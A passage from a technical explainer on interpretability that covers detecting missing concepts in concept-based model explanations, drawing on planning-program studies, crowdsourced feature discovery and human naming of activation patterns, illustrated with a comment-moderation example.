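Leakage can also make the hand-label test misleading. Suppose the "insult" score is usually 0.9 for a direct insult and 0.6 for a quoted one, and the surrogate has learned that the model doesn't flag quoted ones. A labeller correctly records that a quoted comment contains an insult, and the staff replace 0.6 with 1. The surrogate now wrongly predicts a flag. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any error rate below a half, there are cases where correcting the concept raises the average squared error by an arbitrarily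 large amount. In the paper's experiments, which also used true labels, the harm was greater when the concept set was less complete. So a drop in agreement after hand-labelling doesn't show that the detectors were fine. The staff should first refit the surrogate to the hand labels, as in the table above.

### A planning program that can report a missing concept

The game study by Sreedharan and colleagues is the most direct attempt to detect an incomplete vocabulary. Their program answers a player who asks why the computer didn't follow a different plan. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the computer jumps over a skull to reach a key, and the player asks why it didn't just walk left. The program explains either that a move in the player's plan would fail or that the plan would cost more. It is therefore explaining what the computer's model of the game predicts for a move. The researchers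 used the game's own simulator as that model, so its predictions matched what actually happens in the game.

When a move fails, the program searches its list of absent concepts for a precondition, a concept that must be present for the move to work. It takes random walks from states in the two plans and tries the move in each state it reaches. If the move works in a state where a concept is absent, that concept can't be a precondition, and the program removes it from the list. Suppose the move is walking left and the list initially contains "skull not on the left", "holding the key" and "on a ladder". If walking left works in a state where the character has no key, the program removes "holding the key", and if it works in a state where the character isn't on a ladder, the program removes "on a ladder". "Skull not on the left" stays because walking left never works when the skull is on the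 left.

If the vocabulary had contained no concept about the skull, the list would have started with the key and the ladder and ended up empty. With perfect detectors, a true precondition is present whenever the move works, so it stays on the list. An empty list then means that no single concept in the vocabulary accounts for the failure.

The list can be empty even when the vocabulary has the necessary words. If a move works from either a ladder or a rope, the program will strike out both concepts, since each is sometimes absent when the move succeeds. In the terms of the comment example, the explanation was too simple in form. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that software can add compound concepts such as "on a ladder or a rope" without asking anyone.

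A list with concepts left on it is weaker evidence than an empty list. A concept that is present nearly everywhere may stay on the list only because the random walks never reached a state without it. The program could then give an irrelevant concept as the reason without indicating that the right one was missing.

The search for costs works similarly. For each move in the player's plan, the program looks for concepts that guarantee a minimum cost for the move when they are present. For example, it might find that attacking with a skull on the left always costs at least 500. It starts with single concepts and allows larger combinations until the total of these minimum costs exceeds the cost of the computer's plan. If the total is still not high enough after the program has tried combinations as large as the whole vocabulary, it reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

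#### False alarms and a probabilistic search

If a detector misses the true precondition in even one sampled state where the move works, the program permanently eliminates that concept. Suppose a detector misses its concept 0.3 per cent of the time and the program samples 500 such states. If the misses are independent, the program keeps the right concept with probability 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. This explains how the researchers could get false alarms on Montezuma's Revenge with detectors that averaged over 99 per cent accuracy.

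Their probabilistic version gives each concept a starting probability, updates it by Bayes' rule after every sampled state, and removes the concept only if the probability falls below 1 per cent. Suppose a concept is present in half of all states and begins with even odds of being the precondition. Each time the move works and the detector finds the concept, the odds roughly double, so ten such states bring them to about 1,000 to 1. If the detector above then misses the concept once, the odds are divided by about 167, which still leaves 6 to 1 in favour. But a miss in the very first state would push the concept below the cut-off, so the method reduces false alarms but can still produce them.

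With this version, the program found the expected concept in every test. The researchers chose four failing moves in Montezuma's Revenge and used a vocabulary of 20 concepts per screen, made up of the original ten and their negations. For the three moves on the first screen, the right concept ended with a probability of only about 0.5, because it was so common that seeing it was weak evidence, but the program had eliminated all the others. For the fourth move, the right concept reached 0.86.

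The other tests used two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one, pushing had a cost of 10 instead of 1 unless the player had turned on a switch, and in a variant, pushing failed altogether with the switch off. In the other version, pushing from certain pink cells had a cost of 10. The program's average confidence in the right cost explanation was above 0.99 in both versions. The needed concept was in the vocabulary in every test, so these results show that the search can find a concept that is there, but not how reliably the program detects a missing one.

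Students supplied the Sokoban vocabularies, with 25 concepts for the switch version and 38 for the pink-cell version. After seeing three examples from Pac-Man, each student named concepts relevant to four actions. The researchers kept 18 and 32 of these concepts, mainly those that came up often enough in play to train a detector. The switch and the pink cells were among them, so ordinary players did name the concepts that mattered. But a coloured cell on a plain board is hard to overlook, and the missing concept is rarely so obvious in real models.

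#### What players made of the explanations

In one study, 20 students compared an explanation naming the missing precondition with a plain statement that the move had failed, and 19 found the precondition more useful. Another 20 compared a concept-based explanation of costs with a list of the cost of each move. Sixteen preferred the concepts according to the main text, but 14 according to the appendix. The discrepancy matters because the sample is so small. If students had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12 per cent (two-sided binomial test). The paper gives a p-value of 0.03, which matches neither count.

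Students rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at about 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs. Some wanted to know more about the game's rules, such as which moves would have worked.

A separate group played the switch version of Sokoban themselves and saw an explanation whenever they made an invalid move. The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants did not report looking at the explanation. The 23 remaining participants who got concepts finished in 44 seconds on average. The 25 who got a saliency map, a picture highlighting the parts of the screen that mattered most to a trained game-playing network, averaged 134 seconds, even though the map always highlighted the switch. Naming the right concept seems to help much more than highlighting the relevant part of the screen, at least in a game with one hidden rule.

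Sreedharan and colleagues worried that an open request for a new concept after an alarm would bring in irrelevant ones. They suggested showing people a saliency map as a hint and then testing the concepts those people proposed. They didn't try this or the simpler idea of showing a state where the move works beside one where it fails.

### When a related concept takes the missing one's place

Many methods have no equivalent of the empty list. A later paper co-written by Sreedharan, *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), chooses among rules written by experts, such as one that identifies a sweat bee by its green head and the absence of a fuzzy body. The method estimates how often each detector errs and uses those rates to weigh conflicting evidence. This deals thoroughly with faulty detectors, but the method also assumes that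 the experts' rules cover every image, and it rescales the rules' scores to add up to 1. If the only two rules score 0.002 and 0.001, the first gets a confidence of 67 per cent, even if neither fits. The method aims to find the rule that the image truly satisfies, and the paper states that the chosen rule doesn't reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision.

Abid and colleagues tested what happens when the right concept is absent. Their method explains a model's outputs only when they differ from the true label. Given a misclassified picture, it looks for a small set of concepts that would correct the mistake if added to or removed from the network's internal activations. It limits each change to a realistic amount and doesn't add a concept that the picture already contains. It then scores each concept by how much of it the correction uses.

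To produce mistakes with a known cause, the researchers trained 20 image classifiers on five kinds of animal, using training sets that each had one misleading regularity. In one set, every dog was in snow, and the model trained on it recognised 76 per cent of dogs in snow and 12 per cent of other dogs. With the full bank of 168 concepts, the method put the true cause among its top three for an average of 95 per cent of mistakes across the 20 models. For a model trained without the regularities, the figure was 4 per cent.

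They then deleted the true cause from the bank and ran the method again. These are some of the results, with concepts ranked by their average position over 50 mistakes:

| Animal in training | Deleted concept | Top five concepts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Bed | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Dog | Snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Dog | Car | Bus, headlight, motorbike, fence, coach |
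| Bird | Water | Bird, airplane, coach, sand, mountain |
| Bear | Chair | Food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |

Abid and colleagues see this as good news, because the replacements hint at the true cause in almost all the scenarios. Those hints are useful to someone who already suspects that a concept is missing, but they could mislead an analyst who doesn't. "Sofa" and "bedclothes" plausibly explain why a model fails on dogs outdoors, and nothing in the ranking shows that "bed" should have been there. The analyst might collect pictures of dogs without sofas and leave the real problem unfixed.

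A related concept can be mistaken for the missing one only where the two occur together. If an analyst attributes an effect of snow to mountains, the error will show in pictures with snow but no mountains, where the model recognises dogs more often than the explanation predicts. Like the 180 comments, these pictures have the same concept values as ordinary ones but different outputs. If the sample contains no such pictures, no calculation on it can tell the two explanations apart, and the analyst has to find or make some.

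## Asking people to explain differences between examples

After the staff correct the detectors' answers, the surrogate still gets 180 comments wrong. The staff could show these comments to users and ask what the vocabulary is missing, but people tend to answer such questions with generalities. In *Flock*, Cheng and Bernstein (2015) asked crowdworkers for features that predict whether a joke will be popular. The workers offered answers like "it makes me laugh" and "it depends on the person", which don't help to tell one joke from another.

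Asking people to describe examples one at a time has a similar weakness. In *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015) had ten crowdworkers tag ten clips from a dictionary of American Sign Language, all showing the same bearded man in a grey sweatshirt. The workers came up with 33 tags, mostly about his hair, his clothes or the fact that he was gesturing. Every tag fitted all ten clips equally well, so none could be used to tell the signs apart.

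Comparing two examples rules out answers that apply equally to both. If both comments in a pair are sarcastic, sarcasm alone can't explain why the model flagged only one of them. Cheng and Bernstein also cite psychological research in which people noticed surface details when they looked at one example and deeper structure when they compared several. But people can still name irrelevant differences, because any two comments differ in length, subject and dozens of other ways, most of which will have no effect on the model.

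### Two comments from the same row

To avoid hearing about concepts they already have, the staff can take both comments from the same row of the surrogate's table. In an invented pair from the row with no insult, profanity or threat, comment A reads "Another family of lamplighters on our street. There goes the neighbourhood." Comment B reads "Another family with a drum kit on our street. There goes the neighbourhood." The model flagged A but not B. "Lamplighters" stands for the coded slur that the detectors missed, and a participant who knows the code will probably name it.

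A pair from the "insult" row could be "Only an idiot would buy this phone", which the model flagged, and "My brother called me an idiot for buying this phone", which it did not flag. One participant may say that the second comment reports someone else's words, and another may say that its insult is aimed at the writer. Both are right about this pair, so the staff will need other comments to find out which difference affects the model's output.

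For the first pair, the question could read:

> Moderators found no insult, swear word or threat in either of these comments. A program flags some comments for removal. Which of these two do you think it is more likely to flag? Name something that only one comment has that might explain the difference. Choose something that another person could look for in other comments. If you can't find anything, say so.

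Participants learn from the first sentence which answers the staff already have. Asking for something another person could look for discourages answers like "A just feels worse". Because of the last sentence, nobody has to invent a difference.

This wording hides the model's output, as Flock hid the true label. Flock's workers saw one example of each class, guessed which was which and then explained how to tell them apart. Early versions of Flock showed workers the label and asked for a reason. Cheng and Bernstein report that hiding the label made workers think harder about the differences, but they give no figures for the effect.

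Participants who can't see the model's output will guess which comment it flagged from their own ideas of what deserves a flag, and they may never mention a property they consider harmless. To catch such properties, the staff can wait until participants have guessed and given a reason, then reveal which comment the model flagged and ask whether anything else differs between the two comments. They should store the answers from before and after the reveal separately, because a participant who knows the output can easily make up a justification for it.

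The staff should pair clear flags with clear passes and avoid comments that score close to the cut-off. Pairing comments of similar length and subject leaves fewer irrelevant differences to notice. Cheng and Bernstein paired their examples at random and suggest similar pairs as an improvement. However, matching can hide the missing concept. If the model flags comments about immigration and the staff match on subject, both comments in a pair will be about immigration or neither will. It's safer to match some pairs and draw the rest at random from the row.

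### How many pairs to show

Researchers had collected vocabularies from pairs of examples before Flock. In *Discovering a Lexicon of Parts and Attributes*, Maji (2012) showed crowdworkers two pictures of the same kind of thing and asked for five visible differences, each in a form such as "red rudder vs. blue rudder". A program treated words that appeared on both sides, like "rudder", as parts, and words that differed, like "red" and "blue", as properties of those parts. The method was meant to find words that distinguish pictures, not to predict a label or model output.

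Maji used 200 bird photographs, each of a different species, and drew 1,600 random pairs from them. Workers most often mentioned the size of the beak, followed by the length or size of the tail. Their answers covered six of the 12 body parts that the dataset's creators had listed. They missed parts such as the crown and the nape, which are areas of the head that non-experts don't usually name. Workers also compared the birds to familiar ones, such as sparrows and ducks. For 1,000 pairs of aircraft pictures, they most often mentioned the colour of the rudder, which mostly distinguished one airline from another.

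Maji's argument about rare properties helps decide how many pairs to show. If a fraction p of the examples have a property, two examples drawn at random differ in it with probability 2p(1 − p). For a property found in 1 per cent of examples, this is about 2 per cent, so it takes about 50 pairs on average for the difference to appear once. Random pairs are therefore most likely to differ in properties that about half the examples have.

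Pairs with different outputs are much more efficient. If a is the share of flagged comments in a row that have the property and b is the share of unflagged ones, a pair with one of each shows the difference with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

According to the hand labels, the row with no concepts has 80 flagged comments and 500 unflagged ones. All 60 comments with the coded slur are among the flagged ones, so a = 0.75 and b = 0, and three quarters of the pairs from this row will have the slur in exactly one comment. Only 11 per cent of random pairs from all 1,000 comments would.

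Finding a rarer cause takes more pairs. Suppose a property causes eight of the 80 unexplained flags, so a tenth of the pairs have it. Suppose also that three people see each pair, and that each has a one-in-four chance of naming the property when it is there. When a pair has the property, at least one of the three will name it with probability 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58, so the chance is about 0.058 for each pair the staff show. With 50 pairs, the chance that somebody names it is about 95 per cent. The one-in-four figure is a guess, and a short pilot would give a better one.

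### What Flock's workers contributed

Flock predicted true labels on six tasks. For each task, Cheng and Bernstein made 100 random pairs of examples and showed each pair to three workers. They merged similar suggestions from the workers into yes-or-no questions, chose ten of the questions at random, and had workers answer them for every example. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then learned to predict the label from these answers. Collecting and merging the suggestions cost about $35 per task, and labelling cost another $12 per question.

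The table gives the percentage of labels that each method predicted correctly. Each task had two classes of equal size, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Workers guess the label | Automatic features | Workers' features | Both kinds of feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet or Sisley painting | 64 | 69 | 74 | 77 |
| Honest or fake hotel review | 65 | 87 | 72 | 92 |
| Good or mediocre Wikipedia article | 78 | 72 | 78 | 84 |
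| Popular or unpopular joke | 58 | 56 | 63 | 65 |
| Answer the asker chose as best | 60 | 57 | 65 | 71 |
| Truth or lie on video | 53 | – | 61 | – |

The workers' features beat their direct guesses on five tasks and tied on the sixth. Most tasks had only 200 examples, which gives each score a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. The consistency across tasks is better evidence than the result on any one task. For fake reviews, automatic counts of words and word pairs did far better than the workers' features, but adding the workers' features to the counts raised accuracy from 87 to 92 per cent.

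The videos are the most encouraging case for explaining a model. Workers could barely tell lies from truths when asked directly, but a classifier did somewhat better using signs they had named, such as shifting eyes. So people may be able to name useful properties even when they can't predict the outcome themselves.

Workers were poor at judging which properties mattered. Cheng and Bernstein asked ten workers per task to rank the ten features by importance, and compared the rankings with how strongly each feature correlated with the label. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the results ranged from −0.18 to 0.16. For jokes, repetition was the strongest feature, but workers on average ranked it last. The number of workers who suggested a feature was also an unreliable guide to its importance, with agreement between −0.24 and 0.56. The comment staff therefore shouldn't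 discard a term because only one participant thought of it.

### Concentrating on what remains unexplained

Cheng and Bernstein also used Flock to improve the weakest parts of a classifier. In the Wikipedia task, a decision tree first sorted articles by features that software could extract, such as missing citations and very short sections. It did badly on articles with none of these obvious faults. Flock then drew pairs only from that group, and the workers described differences in content, such as whether an article had a strong introduction or covered its topic in detail. Such features raised accuracy by 12 per cent in the parts of the tree where Flock added them.

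By default, Flock requests more features wherever one end point of the tree misclassifies at least 2.5 per cent of all training examples. The rows of the comment surrogate's table are like these end points, except that a mistake means failing to match the model's output. In a sample of 1,000, the threshold would be 25 mismatches. Three rows exceed it: the row with no concepts has 80 mismatches, the row with only profanity has 45, and the row with only an insult has 34. Together they contain 159 of the 180 mismatches. If the staff show 100 pairs and divide them among these rows in proportion to their mismatches, they will take about 50 from the first row, 28 from the second and 22 from the third.

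Takahama, Baba and colleagues (2017), in *AdaFlock*, replaced this threshold with a weight for every example. Their method works in rounds. Workers see some examples of each class and write yes-or-no questions that separate them, other workers answer the questions for every training example, and a new classifier learns from the answers. The program adds the new classifier's vote to those from earlier rounds and gives each example the weight

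w = 1 / (1 + exp(y · H(x)))

Here y is the true label, written as +1 or −1, and H(x) is the weighted total of the votes so far. The program draws examples at random and shows each one to workers with probability w. For an example with a total of 2, w is 0.12 if the classifiers are right and 0.88 if they are wrong, so workers are about seven times as likely to see it when the classifiers are wrong.

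Takahama and colleagues tested AdaFlock on paintings by Monet and Sisley and on videos of spontaneous and posed smiles, with 200 training and 200 test examples for each. They collected ten features from workers in each of ten rounds. The main baseline also used 100 features from workers, but collected them all at once, as Flock does. AdaFlock classified 82 per cent of the test paintings correctly, and the baseline 75.5 per cent. For smiles, the scores were 78 and 71.5 per cent. Workers who guessed the labels directly scored 56 per cent on paintings and 72 per cent on smiles.

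Each lead over the baseline is only 13 test examples out of 200, so chance could account for some of it. The round-by-round results suggest why the method might help. In the fifth round for paintings, someone asked whether the picture showed the ground, and test accuracy rose by 10 percentage points. In the seventh round for smiles, a question about whether the person smiled only briefly added 8 points. AdaFlock matched the baseline's final accuracy after only two or three rounds.

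To use the method on the comment model, the staff would replace the true label y with the model's output. The weights would then rise for comments whose outputs the surrogate gets wrong, whether or not the model itself was right. The program may keep selecting comments that no concept can explain, including those with a mistaken concept value or a score close to the cut-off, so the staff should remove such comments before the first round. AdaFlock also doesn't require the examples it shows together to share concept values, so the staff would have to add that rule.

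### Avoiding the same answer again and again

Comparing randomly chosen examples tends to produce the same obvious differences repeatedly. Zou and colleagues showed workers three examples at a time and asked for a feature that exactly two of them shared. When they chose sign-language clips at random, 60 per cent of the answers were about whether the signer used one hand or two. If half the people in a set of photographs are men and half are women, "male" or "female" is a valid answer for three quarters of random triples.

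They solved this by choosing each triple based on earlier answers. After a worker names a feature, other workers label every example for it. From then on, the program never shows a triple in which a known feature applies to exactly two of the three examples. Once it has "male" and "female", it shows three men or three women, so the next worker has to name a different feature.

Zou and colleagues proved how many questions this can save. In their first setting, the features form a tree in which every branch splits in two, as when natural things divide into plants and animals. Any three examples then include two that share a branch the third is not on, so the question always has an answer. Because the program skips triples that known features can resolve, each answer is a new feature, and the program finds M features with M questions.

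If someone fixes all the questions in advance, finding all M features with probability one half takes at least M²/12 questions, because the deepest feature in the tree applies to only two examples and workers can't name it unless both appear in the same triple. If workers always give the most general answer available, the minimum rises to M³/24. For 30 features, the adaptive method needs 30 questions, while a fixed list needs at least 75, or at least 1,125 if workers answer this way.

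The second setting has M independent features, each present with probability p. Exactly two of three random examples share a given feature with probability q = 3p²(1 − p). With unlimited examples, the adaptive method needs at most M/q questions on average, whereas choosing triples at random needs at least 1/(1 − q)^(M − 1) if everyone notices the features in the same order. For 20 features that are each present half the time, the adaptive method needs at most about 53 questions on average, and random triples need more than 7,500. Real workers notice different things, which narrows the difference. These counts leave out the work of labelling every example after each new feature.

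In their experiments, Zou and colleagues used 100 items of each of three kinds and stopped after 35 questions. They counted a feature only if it separated at least 10 per cent of the items from the rest and differed from every other feature on at least 10 per cent of the items. The table gives the average number of features found.

| Method | Sign-language clips | Faces | Ties, tiles and flags |
|---|---|---|---|
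| Adaptive triples | 24.5 | 25.3 | 19 |
| Random triples | 12.5 | 18.7 | 14 |
| Adaptive pairs | 11.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Tagging single items | 9 | 13 | 12 |

Adaptive triples did best every time, though each average comes from only two runs. Adaptive pairs did poorly because a few good features soon separated every pair, so the program had no more pairs to ask about. As in Maji's study, there was no target to predict, so a feature counted if it divided the items, whether or not it related to a label or a model's output.

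The comment staff can use the surrogate's table to skip comparisons they have already resolved. Once they add "coded slur" to the vocabulary, the 60 comments containing it move to a different row. New pairs from the old row will use the remaining 20 flagged comments, so participants will no longer see the slur. The staff should redraw the pairs only after testing a term. If they divided a row by "more than twenty words long" before checking that length affects the model, they would separate comments that still belong together.

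The staff could also show people triples, with two flagged comments and one unflagged comment from the same row, and ask what the flagged ones share that the other lacks. Triples produce fewer coincidental differences. If half of all comments have an irrelevant property, it will appear in the flagged comment but not the unflagged one in a quarter of pairs, and in both flagged comments but not the unflagged one in an eighth of triples. Both flagged comments will contain the coded slur in 56 per cent of triples (0.75²). But a property behind a tenth of the flags will appear in both in only 1 per cent of triples, so pairs are better for finding rare causes.

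### Showing a whole set of errors

Participants who see more than two or three comments at once can look for patterns instead of explaining one case at a time. In *FeatureInsight*, Brooks, Lee and colleagues built a tool for people who design text classifiers. Its users look at documents that a classifier has mislabelled and propose groups of related words as new features. In a controlled experiment, the researchers tested whether sets of errors and visual summaries of the documents helped users think of features. The summaries helped significantly, especially when combined with sets of errors. Users preferred the summaries to the raw text, and they preferred looking at sets only when they also had summaries.

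This suggests that the staff should help participants find the pattern instead of just handing them a list of 80 flagged comments. The staff could first count the words in the row's 80 flagged and 500 unflagged comments, then show participants the words with the largest differences and let them open the comments behind each word. "Lamplighters" would stand out because it appears in 60 flagged comments and no unflagged ones. However, word counts would help little with quoted insults, because "idiot" is counted the same way whether it is quoted or used directly. Pairs are probably more useful for a property like that.

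### The state-pair question for planning programs

The game program of Sreedharan and colleagues can report that none of its concepts explains why a move fails. Students supplied its concepts for Sokoban in a general survey, without comparing a failure with a success. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how the program could use such a comparison to find a missing concept.

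The program shows the user the state in which the move failed next to one in which the same move works, and asks for something present only in the second. Suppose that in Sokoban the player can't push the box because a switch is off. The user might say "the player is in the top half of the board". The program then shows more states in which the push works and asks whether this is true in each. When the user finds one where it isn't, the program asks for another property that is absent from the failed state but present in all the successful states so far, such as "the switch is on", which is true whenever the push works.

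A wrong answer that holds in half of the successful states has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing seven independent checks (0.5⁷). The user judges each picture, so the program doesn't need a detector for the new concept yet. But as in the program's own search, a property that is nearly always present could pass every check without being the cause.

Sreedharan and colleagues recommend choosing successful states that resemble the failed one, so that the differences are easier to spot. A saliency map could again serve as a hint, though this would limit the choice to states in which the program itself would have made the move. They propose the procedure but don't report testing it. They say it suits a concept that the user knows but forgot to mention. If the user doesn't know the concept, the program would have to teach it, and they know of no sufficiently general method for doing so.

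The check needs changing for a classifier. One success without the proposed property rules it out as a precondition, but a comment model may flag comments for several unrelated reasons. Of the 80 flagged comments in the first row, 20 don't contain the coded slur, so the staff would wrongly reject the slur as an explanation if they ruled out a property after one counterexample. They should instead compare how often the property occurs in additional flagged and unflagged comments.

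### When the answer has to explain a model

The crowd studies and the FeatureInsight experiment date from 2012 to 2018, and none of them asked people to explain a model's outputs. Flock, AdaFlock and FeatureInsight all used true labels as the prediction target, and the other two studies had no target. The method of redrawing pairs after each accepted concept still applies, and so does the arithmetic for choosing pairs, because it depends only on how often a property occurs in each group. It is much less certain that people will name the right property.

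When the target is a true label, people's knowledge of the world helps them. Flock's workers correctly pointed out that flowers suggest a Monet. But a model's mistakes may have nothing to do with what people know about the subject. Suppose the comment model has learned to flag comments that mention a particular town, because many abusive comments in its training data came from a local feud. Participants shown one of these flagged comments may say that it "sounds hostile", because that would be a sensible reason to flag it. They would be rationalising the model's mistake instead of describing how the flagged comments differ from the others.

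The staff can estimate roughly how often this happens by including control pairs, in which the model let both comments through. The question above isn't misleading for these pairs, because it doesn't imply that the model flagged either comment. If participants mention tone in 30 per cent of both the real pairs and the control pairs, they may simply notice tone whenever they compare comments. The town is a much better candidate if they mention it in 15 per cent of the real pairs and none of the control pairs. This comparison is only a rough guide. A property that is slightly more common in flagged comments will also come up about equally often in both kinds of pair, so the staff still have to test it directly.

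Participants may also see no difference between the examples. Cheng and Bernstein acknowledge that Flock depends on features that crowdworkers can perceive, and that important features may never come up if they are hard to think of. A text model could respond to an invisible character or an unusual spelling that readers pass over. If most participants see no difference in a pair with clearly different scores, showing it to more people like them is unlikely to help. Showing it to people with different knowledge may help, such as moderators who follow the site's slang and could recognize "lamplighters" as code where others would see only an odd word for the neighbours.

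## Asking people to name patterns found in the model

Participants who compare two comments have to find the differences themselves, and they may overlook the one that affects the model. The staff can instead use an algorithm to find patterns in the model's activations, show people examples of each pattern and ask what the examples have in common. This reverses the order of TCAV, in which a person names a concept first and software then finds its direction in the activations.

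In the row of the comment table with no insult, profanity or threat, the model flags 80 comments and lets 500 through. The staff record the activations a(x) for all 580 comments and run a clustering algorithm on the 80 flagged ones. It might find a group of 60 and a group of 12, with eight comments left over. For each group, the staff train a linear classifier, as in TCAV, to separate the group from the 500 unflagged comments. The classifier gives a direction v, and every comment gets the score a(x) · v. Participants then see comments ordered from low to high score and say what changes along the way, or that they see no pattern.

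The staff should first check each direction on comments that weren't used to find it. A layer may have 768 activations, and a linear classifier with more activations per comment than there are comments can nearly always separate two groups perfectly, even groups drawn at random. Participants may well name a pattern in random groups too.

### Proposing directions that people can name

Many directions that separate two groups well mean nothing to people. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, built a system to predict a direction's nameability, meaning whether people could recognise the property behind it and put it into words. The directions had to separate images by their true labels, which were eight kinds of outdoor scene, such as coasts and highways, and eight kinds of animal, such as lions and giraffes. The system looked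 for directions in simple measurements of colour and layout, not in a neural network's activations.

The system repeats five steps:

1. It classifies the training pictures using the properties people have named so far, counts its mistakes and picks out a group of categories that it often confuses.
2. It looks for a boundary that divides the pictures in this group into two sets with as wide a margin as possible. It then moves each category wholly to the side that holds most of its pictures and trains a linear classifier to tell the sides apart. The direction at right angles to this classifier's boundary is the candidate.
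3. It estimates whether people will be able to name the candidate, and looks for another if the estimate is too low.
4. It shows people 45 pictures, three at each of 15 steps along the direction. It chooses pictures close to the median in every other respect, so that ideally only one property changes from left to right.
5. If people name the property, it adds the classifier to its vocabulary and starts again.

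The third step assumes that nameable directions resemble one another. A linear classifier is a list of weights, and the system fits a probability distribution to the weights of the classifiers that people have already named. It skips a new classifier if its weights are improbable under that distribution. In the experiments, it began doing this once people had named three directions.

Each picture set had only eight categories, so Parikh and Grauman could list every direction the system might propose, 247 for each of the four combinations of picture set and measurement. They showed each direction to 20 crowdworkers, collected nearly 20,000 answers, and used them to simulate the procedure. Workers named the property that changed from left to right, without using the names of objects, scenes or animals, and rated it from 1 ("very subtle") to 4 ("obvious"). Parikh and Grauman counted a direction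 as named if its average rating was at least 3.

The main baseline proposed the most discriminative direction each time, without estimating whether people could name it. For the same number of questions, the full system collected more names and classified new pictures more accurately. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numbers. The system's directions also did better than hand-written lists of properties in three of the four combinations. The exception was the layout measurements of outdoor scenes, which other researchers had designed to capture the properties on the hand-written list. Restricting the vocabulary to nameable properties made the system less accurate than it would have been using every direction, named or not.

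These accuracy results don't show that the names are right. For example, workers called one direction "congested". The system then used the linear classifier's output for every picture, and nobody checked whether the pictures on one side looked congested. The accuracy would have been the same if everyone had called the direction "gloomy".

The filter is also riskier when the aim is to explain a model, because it favours directions similar to those people have already named, and a missing concept may be unlike any of them. Parikh and Grauman acknowledge that the filter could limit exploration, but expect the focus on confused categories to keep the proposals varied. The comment staff could use such an estimate to decide which directions to show first. They should still count a skipped direction as part of the gap, because the model may depend on it even if people have no word for it.

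### How far people agree on names

Parikh and Grauman's workers had no way to say that a direction had no name. The lowest rating was "very subtle", because the researchers wanted people to look for a pattern every time. Only 4 per cent of answers used that rating, so we can't infer much from it about how many directions could really be named. The words workers chose are better evidence. For the 50 most obvious directions, about 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word, compared with about six for the 50 most subtle. Some workers described animal pictures as "lonely", "unfriendly" or "endangered". A photograph can't show that an animal is endangered, so something else must have changed from left to right.

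In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked people to name the patterns a trained network used, and let them leave patterns unnamed. The network classified 200 species of bird, and the researchers studied 12 of them. For each of the 12, they trained a small additional network to compress 4,096 activations into five numbers and reproduce the original network's score for that species as a weighted sum of the five. The typical error was about 0.2 to 0.5 on scores that usually ran from 0 to 50, so the five numbers predicted the network's scores very well before anyone had named them.

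For each picture, the researchers kept the smallest set of numbers that supplied at least 90 per cent of the evidence for the species, on average between one and three. They made a heat map for each number, showing the part of the picture that produced it, which gave about 1,500 maps from 691 pictures. Five annotators sorted the maps into groups and named the groups. The paper lists one annotator's names for four of the species, three to five for each, such as "throat", "forehead" and "tail" for the green jay.

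For most species, the annotators left roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the maps unnamed. They largely agreed about which maps to name, since the most common outcome was that all five named a map and the next most common was that none did. Some unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background, which the researchers regard as a possible warning about the classifier. Others made sense to an annotator but had too few similar maps to form a group. Most annotators named every important map in fewer than half the pictures, though they named at least one in the great majority.

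The annotators agreed more about which maps belonged together than about what to call them. When the researchers matched two people's groups one to one, 78 per cent of the maps that both had named fell into matching groups. Allowing one person's group to match several of the other's raised this to 91 per cent. Groups matched one to one had equivalent names only 57 per cent of the time, but in 98 per cent of cases one name at least covered part of the other, as "wing" covers "open wing". Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2021) again found that participants needed few concepts and agreed substantially about them in a later study of two recognition tasks, *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition*.

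However, people can agree on a name that explains very little. For the black-capped vireo, one annotator explained 88 per cent of the pictures with the word "eye". The heat maps did point to the eye, but nearly every photograph of a bird shows one, so an "eye" detector could hardly help to predict which birds the network calls vireos. The network presumably responds to something about the eye, perhaps the white ring around it. The five numbers captured that property, but the name "eye" doesn't describe it. The names also didn't correspond closely to the numbers. On average, only about half of the named maps from any one number had that number's most common name.

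*ConceptExplainer* (2022) asked ten participants to identify both comprehensible and incomprehensible concepts in a network and give reasons. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier that learns its own unnamed concepts and predicts the true label from them, so its outputs depend on these concepts by design. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, half about this model and half about an earlier one, BotCL. In the naming questions, participants saw a set of pictures illustrating one concept and described it in one or two words. They could instead write "no pattern", much as participants in *ConceptExplainer* could call a concept incomprehensible.

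The names people gave to the new model's concepts were more alike than the names they gave to BotCL's, by up to 0.35 on a measure of similarity in meaning. The paper doesn't report how often people wrote "no pattern", although that figure would show how many of each model's concepts they could name. Researchers also need to exclude "no pattern" answers from a similarity score, because they are identical text and would make a meaningless concept look like one with an agreed name.

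Other questions tested whether people could see a pattern without naming it. Participants looked for an intruder among five pictures, or chose a picture that belonged with four others. Their accuracy was higher for the new model's concepts than for BotCL's, by up to 25 per cent on the first task and 64 per cent on the second. The comment staff could use the intruder question alongside the naming question. If participants find the intruder but give different names, they can probably see a pattern that lacks a common word, whereas a name they agree on without being able to find the intruder is probably a guess.

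### Turning a named pattern into a detector

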